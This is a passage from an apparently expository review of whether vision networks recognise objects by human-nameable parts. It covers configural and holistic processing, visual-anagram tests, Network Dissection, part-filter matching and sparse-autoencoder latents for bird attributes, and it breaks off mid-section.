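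The earlier argument for part names assumed that people divide objects into parts in much the same way. The experiments don't undermine that assumption as a claim about where people see boundaries and what they say about them. But they weaken the further inference an auditor might draw, that a network with features for wheels and beaks recognises things as people do, because people may rely on views, textures, edges or surroundings, depending on the object and the task. For the same reason, finding no part features in a network doesn't show that it recognises objects in an inhuman way.

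### Stored views and parts in networks

None of these experiments shows what a network does. A classifier could rely on named parts even if people never do, for instance if a part happened to separate two species in its training photographs. The experiments are useful to auditors mainly because researchers can run them on networks. They could show the bird classifier two pairs of computer-generated birds, one pair with a straight bill and a curved bill, the other with bills of slightly different lengths, and adjust the differences until both changed the activity in some layer by the same amount. They could then rotate the birds. If the difference in curvature still changed the layer's activity and the difference in length did not, the layer would resemble the people in Biederman and Bar's experiment in that respect. The result wouldn't show that the layer contains geons, for the same reason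 that it didn't show this about people.

The features that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1 look like a mixture of parts and stored views. The network has separate detectors for a dog's head facing left and one facing right, whereas a geon description would be the same for both. These detectors are therefore closer to stored views, although each is a view of a part rather than a whole dog. The car detector has no unit for the relation "above", so the rule that windows go above wheels exists only in its weights. Biederman and Bar distinguish the two theories in almost the same way. A template leaves the relations between parts implicit in their positions, while a structural description makes them explicit.

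If a detector responds only to dog heads facing right, the label "dog head" names the part correctly but omits the viewpoint. An auditor who relied on that label would expect the detector to respond to heads facing left too.

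## Does recognition depend on the arrangement of parts, in people and in networks?

A part label can also leave out where a part is in relation to the others. If you cut up a photograph of a bird and shuffle the pieces, the beak, belly and feet are still there, but they no longer make a bird. A network that only checked for those parts would give the same answer for both images. If the arrangement matters to a network, a list of the parts it detects doesn't fully describe how it recognises birds.

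### Faces and houses

In 1987, Young, Hellawell and Hay joined the top half of one familiar face to the bottom half of another and asked people to name the person in the top half. People took longer when the halves lined up to form a complete face than when one was shifted sideways. The top half was the same either way, but people couldn't ignore the bottom half when the two looked like a single face. The effect disappeared when the faces were upside down.

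Tanaka and Farah (1993) taught people to recognise some faces and then tested them on single features, such as one person's nose. People recognised the nose better in the whole face than alone. With houses, they recognised a feature such as a door about as well either way. Tanaka and Sengco (1997) found that changing the distance between a face's eyes made people worse at recognising its nose and mouth, even though these had not changed. Changing the spacing of a house's windows did not affect how well people recognised its other features.

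Psychologists describe results like these as both "configural" and "holistic", but the two words mean different things. Processing is configural if it depends on how parts are arranged, not only on which parts are present. *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition in neural networks* (Jang, Sinha and Boix, 2024) defines it as the perception of spatial relationships among an object's components. Processing is holistic if the viewer can't judge the parts independently of the whole, as with the joined faces.

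InceptionV1's car detector is configural, because windows above wheels excite it more than wheels above windows. But that doesn't make it holistic, since the network's wheel feature could respond to a wheel the same way whatever is above it. Processing can also be holistic without being configural. Someone who could perceive only a bird's average colour couldn't judge the colour of its belly separately, but rearranging the bird's parts wouldn't change what they perceived. Tanaka and Sengco's experiment is evidence of both in people, because changing the arrangement affected how well they recognised individual parts.

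If a network is only configural, an auditor's list of parts can be correct, but the auditor has to add the relations between the parts. If the network is holistic, the listed parts themselves are doubtful, because how the network processes a beak depends on the rest of the bird.

The results for houses suggest that people can judge the parts of many ordinary objects separately, but arrangement can still matter for recognising them. Samet (2025), in *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials*, recorded brain activity while people looked at shapes with altered contours or arrangements. Two mechanisms seemed to be involved, a brief response to local shape at the back of the brain and a longer response to arrangement in the right temporal cortex.

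It is less clear whether birdwatchers see birds as everyone sees faces. Faces are especially hard to recognise upside down, which psychologists have often taken as a sign of configural processing, or recognition that relies on how parts are arranged. Car experts are also much worse at recognising cars upside down. But as Samet notes, Gerlach found in 2025 that turning pictures upside down had large effects even for objects like cups and chairs, which people can usually identify from local features. Difficulty recognising upside-down pictures is therefore weak evidence that someone relies on the arrangement of parts.

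### Silhouettes in pieces

Early tests of shape perception in networks were encouraging. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) showed drawings of everyday objects to convolutional networks trained on photographs. The networks named 80–90% of the colour drawings correctly and about 40% of the silhouettes. Silhouettes have no texture, so the networks must have used shape in some way to name them.

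Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, investigated what kind of shape information these networks use. They took six silhouettes that the network VGG-19 could recognise, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, and altered each in two ways. One version had its parts rearranged but kept most of the local curves. The other kept the overall shape but had a jagged outline.

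| Silhouettes | VGG-19: correct label in its top five | People: correct after a one-second view |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Jagged outline | 0 of 6 | 92% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that these networks detect local pieces of outline but don't represent an object's overall shape at all. In their four other experiments, which included outline drawings and glass figurines, they also found little sign that networks used overall shape. But only this experiment altered local and overall shape separately, and it used six images and one network. Rearranging the parts had some effect: on average, VGG-19 gave the correct label 2.26 times as much probability when the silhouettes were intact. The jagged outlines also introduced misleading clues. VGG-19's guesses for them included poodles and curly-coated retrievers, so it may have mistaken the jagged edges for fur.

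People may have seen the parts despite their low score. One person described the rearranged violin as "some pieces of a broken guitar". Unlike VGG-19, people apparently needed the parts to be in the right places before they would call something a violin.

The pieces of outline that VGG-19 relied on need not be parts either. Its guesses for a bear silhouette with a simplified, mostly straight outline included a warplane, a stretcher and a studio couch. These objects share straight edges and a few short curves with the silhouette, but people wouldn't call those edges and curves parts of a bear.

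In 2019, Brendel and Bethge showed how much a network could achieve while ignoring arrangement almost completely. Their BagNets look at an image through many small windows. For each category c, a BagNet calculates how strongly each window u suggests that category, and then averages:

score(c) = average over all windows u of s(c, u)

Moving the contents of a window elsewhere in the image doesn't change the average. A BagNet with windows 33 pixels wide, on images 224 pixels wide, chose the correct category for 61% of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. With windows only 9 pixels wide, it was correct for 41%. Ordinary networks don't necessarily work this way, but a fairly good score on ImageNet is no evidence that a network uses the arrangement of parts.

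Baker and Elder tested this further in 2022. They cut silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves. This changed the overall shape but preserved much of the local outline. People became significantly worse at recognising the objects, but the networks were not as sensitive to the change. York University's *Study* (2022), a press release about the work, says that people see objects "using configural shape perception" and that such networks do not. One limitation is that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing.

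Networks may ignore arrangement because they can't learn to use it, or because another cue is easier to learn. In *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, Jarvers and Neumann (2024) trained networks on simple artificial images in which both shape and colour indicated the category. For example, wide rectangles were red or blue, while tall ones were green or magenta. Nearly all the networks learned to use colour and ignored shape. When shape was the only cue, some networks still failed, but several convolutional networks learned to use it almost perfectly. Similarly, a bird classifier may never learn how a bird's parts fit together, even if it could, when plumage or reeds are enough to classify the image.

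### Two animals from sixteen squares

Researchers have often measured a network's use of shape with pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People nearly always answer "cat", while the standard convolutional network ResNet-50 chooses the texture for 70–80% of them. But a network's score on this test, called its "shape bias", can rise simply because the network has become worse at recognising textures.

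Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to measure sensitivity to arrangement without setting shape against texture. Their index compares how stable a network's activity is when an image is moved, turned or resized with how stable it is when the image is scrambled. A network sensitive to arrangement should be stable in the first case but not in the second. Training ResNet-50 on images with altered textures raised its shape bias from 0.21 to 0.81, but raised the index only from 0.242 to 0.250. Across 92 networks, the index was low or modest.

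*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that requires a network to name objects. Each visual anagram is a pair of pictures made from the same sixteen square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

They made the pictures with an image generator, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the result fits a description. At each step, the generator made two estimates of the noise to remove. The first, ε₁, was for turning the current image into a wolf, and the second, ε₂, was for turning the rearranged image into an elephant. They combined the estimates as

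ε = ε₁ + Π⁻¹(ε₂)

where Π⁻¹ returns the pieces to their original positions. Each square therefore gradually took on a pattern that suited both animals.

There were 72 pairs, showing nine kinds of animal. The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the fraction of pairs in which a network f names both animals correctly:

CSS(f) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ′]

Here N is the number of pairs, xᵢ and xᵢ′ are the two pictures in a pair, and yᵢ and yᵢ′ are the animals they show. The bracketed term is 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Someone guessing at random would get both right with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network that responded only to the sixteen pieces, wherever they were, would give the same answer to both pictures in a pair, so it could identify half the pictures correctly and still score zero.

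In principle, a network could rely on the seams instead of the overall arrangement, since different edges meet in each version. The researchers also cropped the pictures from 256 to 224 pixels a side before testing, which trimmed the outer pieces and left the pictures imperfectly matched. BagNets provide a check on both problems. Their windows can straddle a seam, and they would detect a missing strip, but they can't relate distant pieces to each other. They scored close to chance, so neither problem seems to have helped the networks much.

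### Which networks recognise both animals

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. These are some of the results:

| Network | Training images | Pairs correct | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNets (three sizes) | With category labels | 1 to 4 of 72 | 1.4–5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | With category labels | 12 of 72 | 16.67% |
| ViT-B/16 | With category labels | 17 of 72 | 23.61% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Without labels | 44 of 72 | 61.11% |
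| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | With captions | 56 of 72 | 77.78% |

For comparison, people saw each picture for three-quarters of a second, then a burst of visual noise, and then picked one of the nine animals. The best networks came close to the human score.

The last three networks in the table are vision transformers, which divide an image into a grid of patches and can combine information from any of them. The low score of ViT-B/16 shows that this ability isn't enough to do well on the anagrams. ViT-B/16 is slightly more accurate than SigLIP on ImageNet (76% against 75%), but SigLIP recognised more than three times as many anagram pairs. An auditor who knew only their ImageNet results would have no reason to expect this difference.

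The earlier claim that networks have no access to overall shape is therefore out of date, at least for the best of these networks. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that most of the transformers tested could use shape to separate an object from its background, though they may use texture as well.

Shape bias and the CSS had a correlation of 0.64 across the 86 networks, but three methods that greatly increase shape bias had little or no effect on the CSS. The CSS also correlated more strongly with how much a network relied on the object rather than the background (0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias). A bird classifier built on a high-scoring network might therefore be less likely to rely on reeds in the background. This is only a pattern across networks, so an auditor would still have to test the classifier.

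It isn't clear why some networks score so much higher. Doshi and colleagues emphasise the training method, but the top networks also learned from far more images than an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Quantity alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because convolutional networks trained on around a billion images were not among the top scorers in their tests. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train the same network by different methods on the same images.

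### Where the arrangement comes in

Next, Doshi and colleagues looked for the stage at which DINOv2 combines information from different parts of the picture. DINOv2 divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, each much smaller than an anagram piece. Each patch takes in information from others through attention. One layer at a time, the researchers restricted each patch's attention either to neighbours at most two steps away or to everything except those neighbours. They did not restrict the summary that the network uses to produce its answer, so it could still draw on every patch.

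Restricting DINOv2's attention to nearby patches greatly reduced its CSS, especially in the middle layers, while excluding nearby patches made little or no difference. The restriction had less effect on ViT-B/16, which has a low CSS. DINOv2 therefore appears to process patches locally at first, relate distant patches in its middle layers, and then combine the results into an answer.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two conditions remove very different numbers of patches. A patch and its neighbours within two steps make up at most 13 of the 256 patches, so allowing only these removes about 95% of what a patch could attend to, while excluding them removes about 5%. The damage might come partly from losing so many patches rather than from losing the distant ones in particular. The smaller effect on ViT-B/16 counts against this, since that network lost a similar share, but a better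 control would let each patch attend to 13 distant patches chosen at random.

A second analysis didn't depend on attention, so it could include convolutional networks. It compared the activity that two pictures produced in each layer, using three kinds of pairs:

- the same pieces but different animals, as in an anagram
- different pieces and different animals
- different pieces but the same animal

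In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another network with a CSS of 77.78%, pictures with the same pieces were the most similar. Just past the middle, pictures of the same animal began to resemble each other more than pictures of different animals did. By the last layers, pictures of the same animal were the most similar, and sharing pieces no longer made two pictures more alike. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces were the most similar in every layer.

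Networks with a higher CSS tended to have final layers that were influenced more by the animal (a correlation of 0.80) and less by the pieces (−0.70). Some of this is expected, because a network that names both animals correctly must distinguish the two pictures in an anagram somewhere. But the pattern was even stronger among DINOv2 networks, which were trained without category labels, before a classifier was added.

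These results don't establish holistic processing in the strict sense, although Doshi and colleagues use the word "holistic" in their title. The CSS requires a network to use arrangement, but doesn't test whether it can still classify a piece independently of its surroundings. Even in the last layers of EVA-CLIP, a linear probe might identify individual pieces. A test closer to the face experiments would train a probe to read the colour of a bird's crown, then replace the lower half of the bird with that of another species. If the probe's output changed when the halves lined up but not when one was shifted sideways, the network would resemble people looking at joined faces.

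Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *When Models See Wholes*, separated information about each patch's position from information about its content. In networks with a high CSS, the spatial layout stayed intact into deeper layers, while the content of each patch increasingly reflected its surroundings. Removing the influence of the surroundings in the middle layers made the CSS collapse. A late-layer feature that responds at the position of a beak may therefore depend on much more than the beak.

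### Quadrilaterals and simple drawings

All quadrilaterals have the same parts: four sides and four corners. Whether one is a square or an irregular shape depends on how those parts relate, such as whether the sides are parallel or equal in length. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues, 2026) uses eleven quadrilaterals to compare people with recent networks.

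People searched for the odd one out among several shapes, and the researchers treated pairs that were easier to tell apart as less alike. They also measured how different the same pairs were in each network's activity. In the best networks, these differences correlated with the human ones at nearly 0.9, while a model based on a list of geometric properties, such as right angles and parallel sides, reached only 0.68. The comparison favours the networks somewhat, because the researchers used whichever layer of each network matched people best. Still, a network could hardly match people so closely without representing how the sides relate to each other.

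A second task used 68 line drawings, which people had to remember and pick out from similar ones. In one of the best networks, the similarities among the drawings' representations predicted people's response times with a correlation of 0.54. Adding the length of the shortest set of instructions for drawing each shape raised the correlation to 0.71, so the network didn't fully capture whatever makes a regular shape easy for people.

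The third task is the most relevant to parts. It used 24 things, each shown as a photograph, as a realistic line drawing and as a few simple shapes, such as an ellipse and a triangle for a fish. The simplest drawings have no useful texture and almost no realistic detail, so the viewer must rely on a few crude parts and their positions. The researchers ranked the 24 pictures in one format by how closely each matched a given picture in another format. In the best network, the correct match had an average rank of 2.2, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give 12.5. Pajot and colleagues take people's rank to be 1, because people recognise all the drawings immediately.

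The networks did well on this task, but not as well as people. They may have had trouble with the unfamiliar style rather than with assembling the parts. In the first two tasks, the networks that matched people best were mainly those trained on the most images. In the third, the training method mattered more, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the number of images because some methods are mostly used with very large collections.

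### Squares are not parts

The anagram pieces are squares, cut without regard to what they contain. An elephant's trunk might run across three of them, so that it appears only in the elephant arrangement. A network could then recognise the elephant by detecting a trunk, without checking where it is relative to the legs. Every score in the table is therefore consistent with the view that networks work by detecting named parts.

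Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the configuration of whole objects and didn't directly test how networks compose objects from parts. Their attention experiment doesn't settle whether networks do this, because a network would need to connect distant patches both to detect a long trunk and to relate a trunk to a leg.

A better test would keep the named parts whole and move them around. Baker and colleagues came close with their rearranged silhouettes, but they used only six, and nobody seems to have tried them on the networks with the highest CSS. Researchers could also use the outlines in PASCAL-Part to cut out a bird's head, wings and feet and put them back in the wrong places. If a network still recognised the bird, a list of the bird's parts might describe well what the network uses. Otherwise, the description would also need to include how the parts are arranged.

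The anagrams do show that a list of local pieces is not enough. Let L(x) be a list of everything that detectors find inside the individual squares of picture x, without their positions. The two pictures in an anagram have the same squares, so apart from the cropping,

L(x) = L(x′)

A rule that uses only L could not answer "wolf" for one image in a pair and "elephant" for the other, but SigLIP gets both animals right in 56 of the 72 pairs. An auditor who described SigLIP only by listing the pieces it detected would leave out whatever makes its two answers differ.

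The same plausibly goes for lists of named parts, since networks with a high CSS preserve the spatial layout in their deeper layers. But a network may carry information that it doesn't use. For networks with a high CSS, an auditor should record where parts have to be as well as which parts are present, and should check whether each part feature depends on the rest of the object. To check this, the auditor could adapt Tanaka and Sengco's experiment by moving a bird's feet further apart, leaving the beak alone, and seeing whether the activity of the "beak" feature changes.

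Part names can fail for a different reason in networks with a low CSS. These networks may not depend on how parts are arranged, but the local patches they use may not be parts. A window 9 pixels wide is too small to contain a whole beak in most photographs. When Baker and colleagues showed VGG-19 a glass figurine of a great white shark, it assigned higher probabilities to "warplane" and "airliner" than to the correct label, probably because a shark's fins and tail look a bit like a plane's wings and tail. If a feature responds to both fins and wings, "fin" and "wing" are equally misleading names for it.

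These scores don't carry over directly to the bird classifier, because wolves and elephants have different overall shapes, whereas two species of sparrow have the same parts in the same places and differ mostly in their markings. A network with a very low CSS might tell the sparrows apart perfectly. The auditor can begin by cutting photographs of birds into squares, shuffling them and seeing whether the classifier still identifies the species. If it usually does, it may need only the stripes, and "belly" in "striped belly" may describe where the stripes are rather than anything the classifier uses.

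## How many human parts can be found among a network's features?

A bird classifier that needs only the stripes may have no feature for bellies. Researchers have tried to measure how many human parts do have features, but their results are hard to compare because they count different things. Some start from a list of parts and count how many have a matching feature, while others start from the features and count how many match a part. A network with thousands of features could have one for every part on the list even if most of its features match no part.

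### Scoring a unit by overlap

Network Dissection, which Freiesleben criticised for accepting loose matches, starts from the features. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced it for convolutional networks. Each unit in these networks, which many papers call a filter, produces a map of where in the picture it responds.

The researchers collected pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, including 234 parts. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activity exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. The positions above the threshold are the unit's active region. The unit's score for a concept is the overlap measure described earlier, with areas added up over all the relevant pictures. For example, if the active region covers 20,000 pixels, beaks cover 30,000, and they share 10,000, the score is 10,000/40,000 = 0.25. The unit gets the label with the highest score if that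 score is above 0.04. This cut-off is low, since two regions of equal size exceed it if they share 8% of their area.

Very small parts may still fall short of the 0.04 threshold. If we ignore a detail about which pictures count, a region that covers 0.5% of all positions can't score above 0.04 for a part that covers less than 0.02% of them, even if the region contains every example of the part.

Zhou and colleagues studied an AlexNet trained on scenes such as kitchens and coasts. Human raters confirmed a description for 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. Of these, 114 responded to objects and only 16 to parts. The first two layers had no part units. Raters accepted Network Dissection's labels for the 16 part units 75% of the time, compared with 88% for descriptions by other people.

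So only about 6% of the units in that layer matched a part. But objects play the role of parts in a scene. A lamp is to a bedroom roughly what a beak is to a bird. Bau and colleagues suggest that scene classifiers develop many object detectors because a scene consists of several objects. A follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), also studied a scene classifier and found units for a wide range of objects. A network that has to recognise birds might well have a larger share of part units.

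Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to look for concepts in single units. They replaced the layer's 256 units with random combinations that preserved all of the layer's information, and the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Training therefore seems to align some concepts with single units, even though the network could do its task equally well without this alignment.

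### Thirty-four parts out of 105

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues trimmed PASCAL-Part to 105 parts. For each part, they looked for detectors among the filters of a version of AlexNet trained to find 20 kinds of object in photographs.

The researchers did several things to make the parts easier to detect. They cropped each picture to the object in question, so a filter for cows' heads only had to locate the head on a cow. They used pictures that the network had already been trained on. A filter in the last layer responds to a region that covers most of the object, so for each filter and part they fitted a formula that moved and resized this region to match the part. They also combined several filters for each part, using a search procedure to choose a good combination. In the last layer, these combinations contained about 19 filters on average.

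They measured success by average precision, which is high when a detector finds most examples of a part with few false alarms. In the last layer, the best single filter for each part scored 6.1% on average without the resizing and 19.0% with it. The chosen combinations of filters scored 24.2%, but all 256 filters together scored only 9.2%.

The number of parts found depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Parts found, out of 105 |
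|---|---|
| Average precision above 30% | 34 |
| At least half the examples detected, ignoring false alarms | 71 |
| People recognise the part in a filter's ten strongest pictures | 59 |

The difference between 34 and 71 is due to false alarms, as many combinations respond to most examples of a part but also to many other things. The third criterion does not reveal this problem because it is based only on the strongest responses. An auditor who labels a feature from fifty photographs also looks only at the strongest responses.

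Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call 34 a modest number given all the help, but even that may be too high. With the cropping and resizing, a single filter in AlexNet's first layer scored 73% for the body of a bottle and 43% for the torso of a cow. Such a filter covers a patch 11 pixels wide and can detect little more than an edge or a colour. It probably scored well because a large box near the middle of a cropped cow usually overlaps the torso. Some of the largest parts could therefore pass the 30% test even if the network has no feature for them.

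Larger parts tended to score better (a correlation of 0.7). For example, the score was 72.3% for horses' torsos and 6.6% for their ears. But bicycle wheels and people's heads scored around 60% despite being fairly small. Scores also varied with the training task. The average score for the last layer was 24.2% in the network trained to find objects and 18.1% in one trained on scenes.

### The filters that matter most

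The human judgements in the table come from a second experiment, which started from the filters. For each filter and each of the 16 kinds of object, an annotator saw the ten pictures that activated the filter most strongly, with the active regions highlighted. The annotator judged whether at least seven of the ten showed the same thing and, if so, named it. For each kind of object, an average of 7% of the filters (18 of 256) matched a part. Another 3% matched a background such as grass, and 10% matched something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together. The annotators could not identify a concept for most of the other filters.

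The share of filters that match a part of some object is probably well above 7%, because that figure counts a filter for cats' ears as a failure when the pictures show cars or bottles. Eighteen filters for each of 16 kinds of object make 288 matches, which is more than the number of filters in the layer. Some filters match parts of several objects, though, so others may have no match.

The annotators could use any name they liked, and they named more than two dozen parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't contain, such as the belly of a bird. For several animals, they preferred "back" or "belly" to PASCAL-Part's "torso".

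One filter responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it may detect something people are not aware of. Another guess is that it responds to whatever an object stands on. An auditor could test this by checking whether it also responds to chair legs.

The researchers also measured how much each filter contributed to recognising each kind of object. If s is the network's score for the correct object and s′ is its score with the filter switched off, the filter's importance is

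the average of s − s′ over pictures of that object

Only about nine of the 256 filters stood out for any one kind of object. Switching off those filters lowered the average score from 69.2 to 20.6, while switching off all the others lowered it only to 40.4.

Among these important filters, 40% matched a part, compared with 7% of all filters. This gives some support to using part names, because the filters that match parts are concentrated where an auditor should look first. Another 30% matched something else, mostly pieces of parts or groups of parts, so a slightly richer vocabulary of parts would cover most of the important filters. About four filters for each kind of object come close to meeting both of Freiesleben's conditions for representing a concept, since they respond to the part and removing them affects the output.

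A critic can point out that 60% of the most important filters don't match a named part. About 18% match nothing that people could identify, so an audit limited to part names would miss some of what the network depends on most. The less important filters also matter collectively, and nearly all of them lack a part name.

The contrast between 7% and 40% may also arise because the 7% figure includes filters that hardly respond to cats. Such filters can't contribute much to recognising cats, and the ten cat pictures that activate each one most strongly are unlikely to have anything in common. They therefore lower the figure without revealing much about what the network uses. It would be fairer to compare the important filters with others that respond about as strongly to the same kind of object.

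### Parts spread across many filters

A network could represent a part by a pattern across many filters, none of which matches the part on its own. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, looked for such patterns in VGG-16, a larger convolutional network. At each position in a picture, they recorded the activity of all the filters in a layer as a vector and scaled it to a fixed length. They grouped similar vectors into clusters. A new patch counts as an example of a cluster if its vector is close enough to the cluster's centre.

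They tested the clusters on six kinds of vehicle, using pictures in which people had marked points such as wheels and headlights. For each point, they compared the best cluster with the best single filter, and with a detector trained on labelled examples. The average precision for three of the vehicles was:

| Vehicle | Best filter | Best cluster | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 38% | 45% | 58% |
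| Motorbike | 35% | 45% | 56% |
| Train | 25% | 30% | 49% |

The clusters did better than single filters, but not as well as the trained detectors. The layer therefore contains more information about these parts than either single filters or clusters reveal. The comparison with single filters somewhat favours the clusters, because the researchers made a separate set of clusters for each kind of vehicle, while the network uses the same filters for a thousand categories.

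Wang and colleagues then made a longer list of parts that covered most of each vehicle. On this list, the best clusters for cars averaged 53% and the best filters 36%. But the list was partly designed around how small patches look. It distinguished parts by viewpoint and included entries such as "front bumper and ground". The higher score shows that clusters match recurring patches well, but it is weaker evidence that they match the parts people normally name.

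Even with this list, clusters and parts did not match one to one. There were at least four times as many clusters as parts, and several clusters often covered different areas of one part. Many clusters also responded to two or three parts that looked alike, such as the side and front windows of a car. Others responded to the sky behind aeroplanes or the track under trains.

Researchers can also test for parts without using a list of names. People find it harder to pick out a broken object among intact copies if the break is at a natural boundary between parts than if it is elsewhere, so an object divided at a natural boundary must look more like the original. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* describes a test for the same effect in VGG-16, using the index

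(dᵤ − dₙ)/(dᵤ + dₙ)

where dₙ is the distance in a layer's activity between the intact object and one cut at a natural boundary, and dᵤ is the distance for an unnatural cut. A positive value means that the layer resembles people in this respect. The index was positive in the middle layers but negative in later ones.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, by contrast, found that VGG-16's filters matched named parts increasingly well up to the last convolutional layer. A layer can therefore have relatively good detectors for named parts without treating the boundaries between parts as people do.

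### Matching latents to attributes of birds

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to find patterns across units. Klotz and colleagues applied them to the vision transformers CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2. They represented each photograph as a single list of numbers, so a latent is on or off for the whole photograph and has no active region to compare with the outline of a beak. Instead, they compared the photographs that activate a latent with those that have a given attribute.

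Let Y be the set of photographs with the attribute and Z the set that activates the latent. Precision is the fraction of Z that has the attribute, and recall is the fraction of Y that activates the latent:

P = |Y ∩ Z| / |Z| and R = |Y ∩ Z| / |Y|

The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R) = 2|Y ∩ Z| / (|Y| + |Z|)

F1 is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. In one-to-one matching, each attribute gets the single latent with the highest F1.

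Many-to-one matching builds a small group of latents for each attribute. The group counts as active when at least one of its latents is. The procedure first picks the best latent, using a variant of F1 that can give more weight to precision. It then sets aside the photographs that this latent accounts for and picks the latent that best matches the rest. It stops when another latent would not improve the group's F1, or when the group has three latents.

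The overall matching score is the average over all n attributes,

(1/n) Σₐ F1(Yₐ, Gₐ)

where Yₐ is the set of photographs with attribute a, and Gₐ is the set that activates at least one latent in its group. Larger dictionaries produce more matches by luck, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

Groups consistently matched the attributes better than single latents did, but for every type of SAE they fell well short of the linear probes mentioned earlier. Some attributes had good matches, such as "cone-shaped bill", where the four photographs that activated the group most strongly all had the attribute. None of the top four did for "purple underparts", which few birds have.

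### Stripes, bellies and striped bellies

A low score doesn't always mean that the relevant features are missing. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show a striped belly. One latent responds to stripes anywhere on the bird and is active for 300 photographs. Another responds to bellies and is active for 800. Both are active for 240 photographs, including all 100 that show a striped belly.

| Latents that must be active | Photographs selected | Precision | F1 |
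|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 300 | 33% | 0.50 |
| Belly | 800 | 13% | 0.22 |
| Either | 860 | 12% | 0.21 |
| Both | 240 | 42% | 0.59 |

Joining the latents with "or" gives a lower score than either has alone, because it includes birds with plain bellies and birds with stripes on other parts, while the attribute requires both latents at once. The many-to-one procedure would therefore choose the stripes latent, which already covers every striped belly, and stop at 0.50 without using the belly latent. This is awkward because Klotz and colleagues motivate their procedure with "striped belly" split into a stripes latent and a belly latent.

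Joining latents with "or" works well when a dictionary splits an attribute into cases. Suppose one latent is active only for the 60 striped bellies with bars, and another only for the 40 with streaks. Their F1 scores for "striped belly" are 0.75 and 0.57, but joining them with "or" gives a score of 1.

"And" does better for stripes and bellies, but it is only an approximation. In 140 of the 240 photographs that activate both latents, the bird has a visible belly but its stripes are elsewhere, such as on its back. No rule that uses only these two latents can separate these photographs from the 100 that show striped bellies, because both latents are on in all 240. This is the binding problem again, and to solve it, the SAE would need a latent for striped bellies or the auditor would need to know where in the picture each feature responds.

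In Klotz and colleagues' study, the latents for "orange upperparts" apparently encoded the colour but not the body part. Three of the four photographs that most strongly activated them showed birds with orange underparts instead.

The example also complicates the comparison with linear probes, because a probe adds up evidence and so can come close to requiring both properties. If stripes and a belly each add 1, a cut-off of 1.5 selects only photographs with both. Some of the gap between the latents and the probes may come from joining latents with "or", rather than from a lack of suitable latents. Klotz and colleagues could check this by also allowing "and" in their matching procedure.

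### Changing one attribute at a time

Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to edit photographs so that each differs from its original in one attribute. After a classifier and people had checked the results, the dataset had 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes. A later blind check suggested that about one in ten of the pairs the classifier had passed was still faulty.

Let g be 1 if any latent in an attribute's group is active and 0 otherwise. For each pair, they calculated

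δ = g(edited picture) − g(original picture)

for both the attribute they had added and the one they had removed. The edit score is

average δ for added attributes − average δ for removed attributes

If an edit turns a solid belly into a striped one, the latents for "striped belly" should switch on (δ = 1) and those for "solid belly" should switch off (δ = −1), so a perfect score is 2.

Better matches did not always respond better to edits. One type of SAE, trained on CLIP, matched the attributes best with 2,048 latents, but its edit score peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. This may be because a large dictionary has room for latents that respond to particular species. A latent for one striped species may match "striped belly" fairly well in ordinary photographs, but stay off when someone paints stripes on a different species.

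For two other types of SAE trained on CLIP, however, the two scores rose and fell together, and for a fourth type the edit score stayed roughly level. The declines were mostly milder with DINOv2, where one type did best on the edits with its largest dictionaries. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, which is reasonable general advice, but an auditor would still have to test the dictionary in use.

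The edit score also can't show that a latent is tied to the right part. Painting stripes on a plain bird's belly would switch on both a latent for striped bellies and a latent for stripes anywhere. To tell them apart, the auditor has to paint the stripes on the bird's back instead and see whether the latent stays off.

Klotz and colleagues measured how often the latents for unedited attributes changed. For birds, the rate was about 21%, which they consider low. But this average includes many attributes unrelated to the edit, such as bill shape when the edit concerns stripes. The rate could therefore be much higher for closely related attributes, such as striped backs and striped bellies.

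### Asking a language model to name the part

A vision-language model passes the output of an image network to a language model, which can answer questions about the picture. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) used such models in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* to test whether part names can be read from small patches of a picture. They used 2,840 part regions from 567 photographs of people and six kinds of animal.

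At each layer of the language model, they took the activity for a patch and applied the step that the model normally uses to choose its next word. This ranks every entry in the model's vocabulary. If a region shows a cat's tail and "tail" comes in position r out of V, the score is

1 − log r / log V

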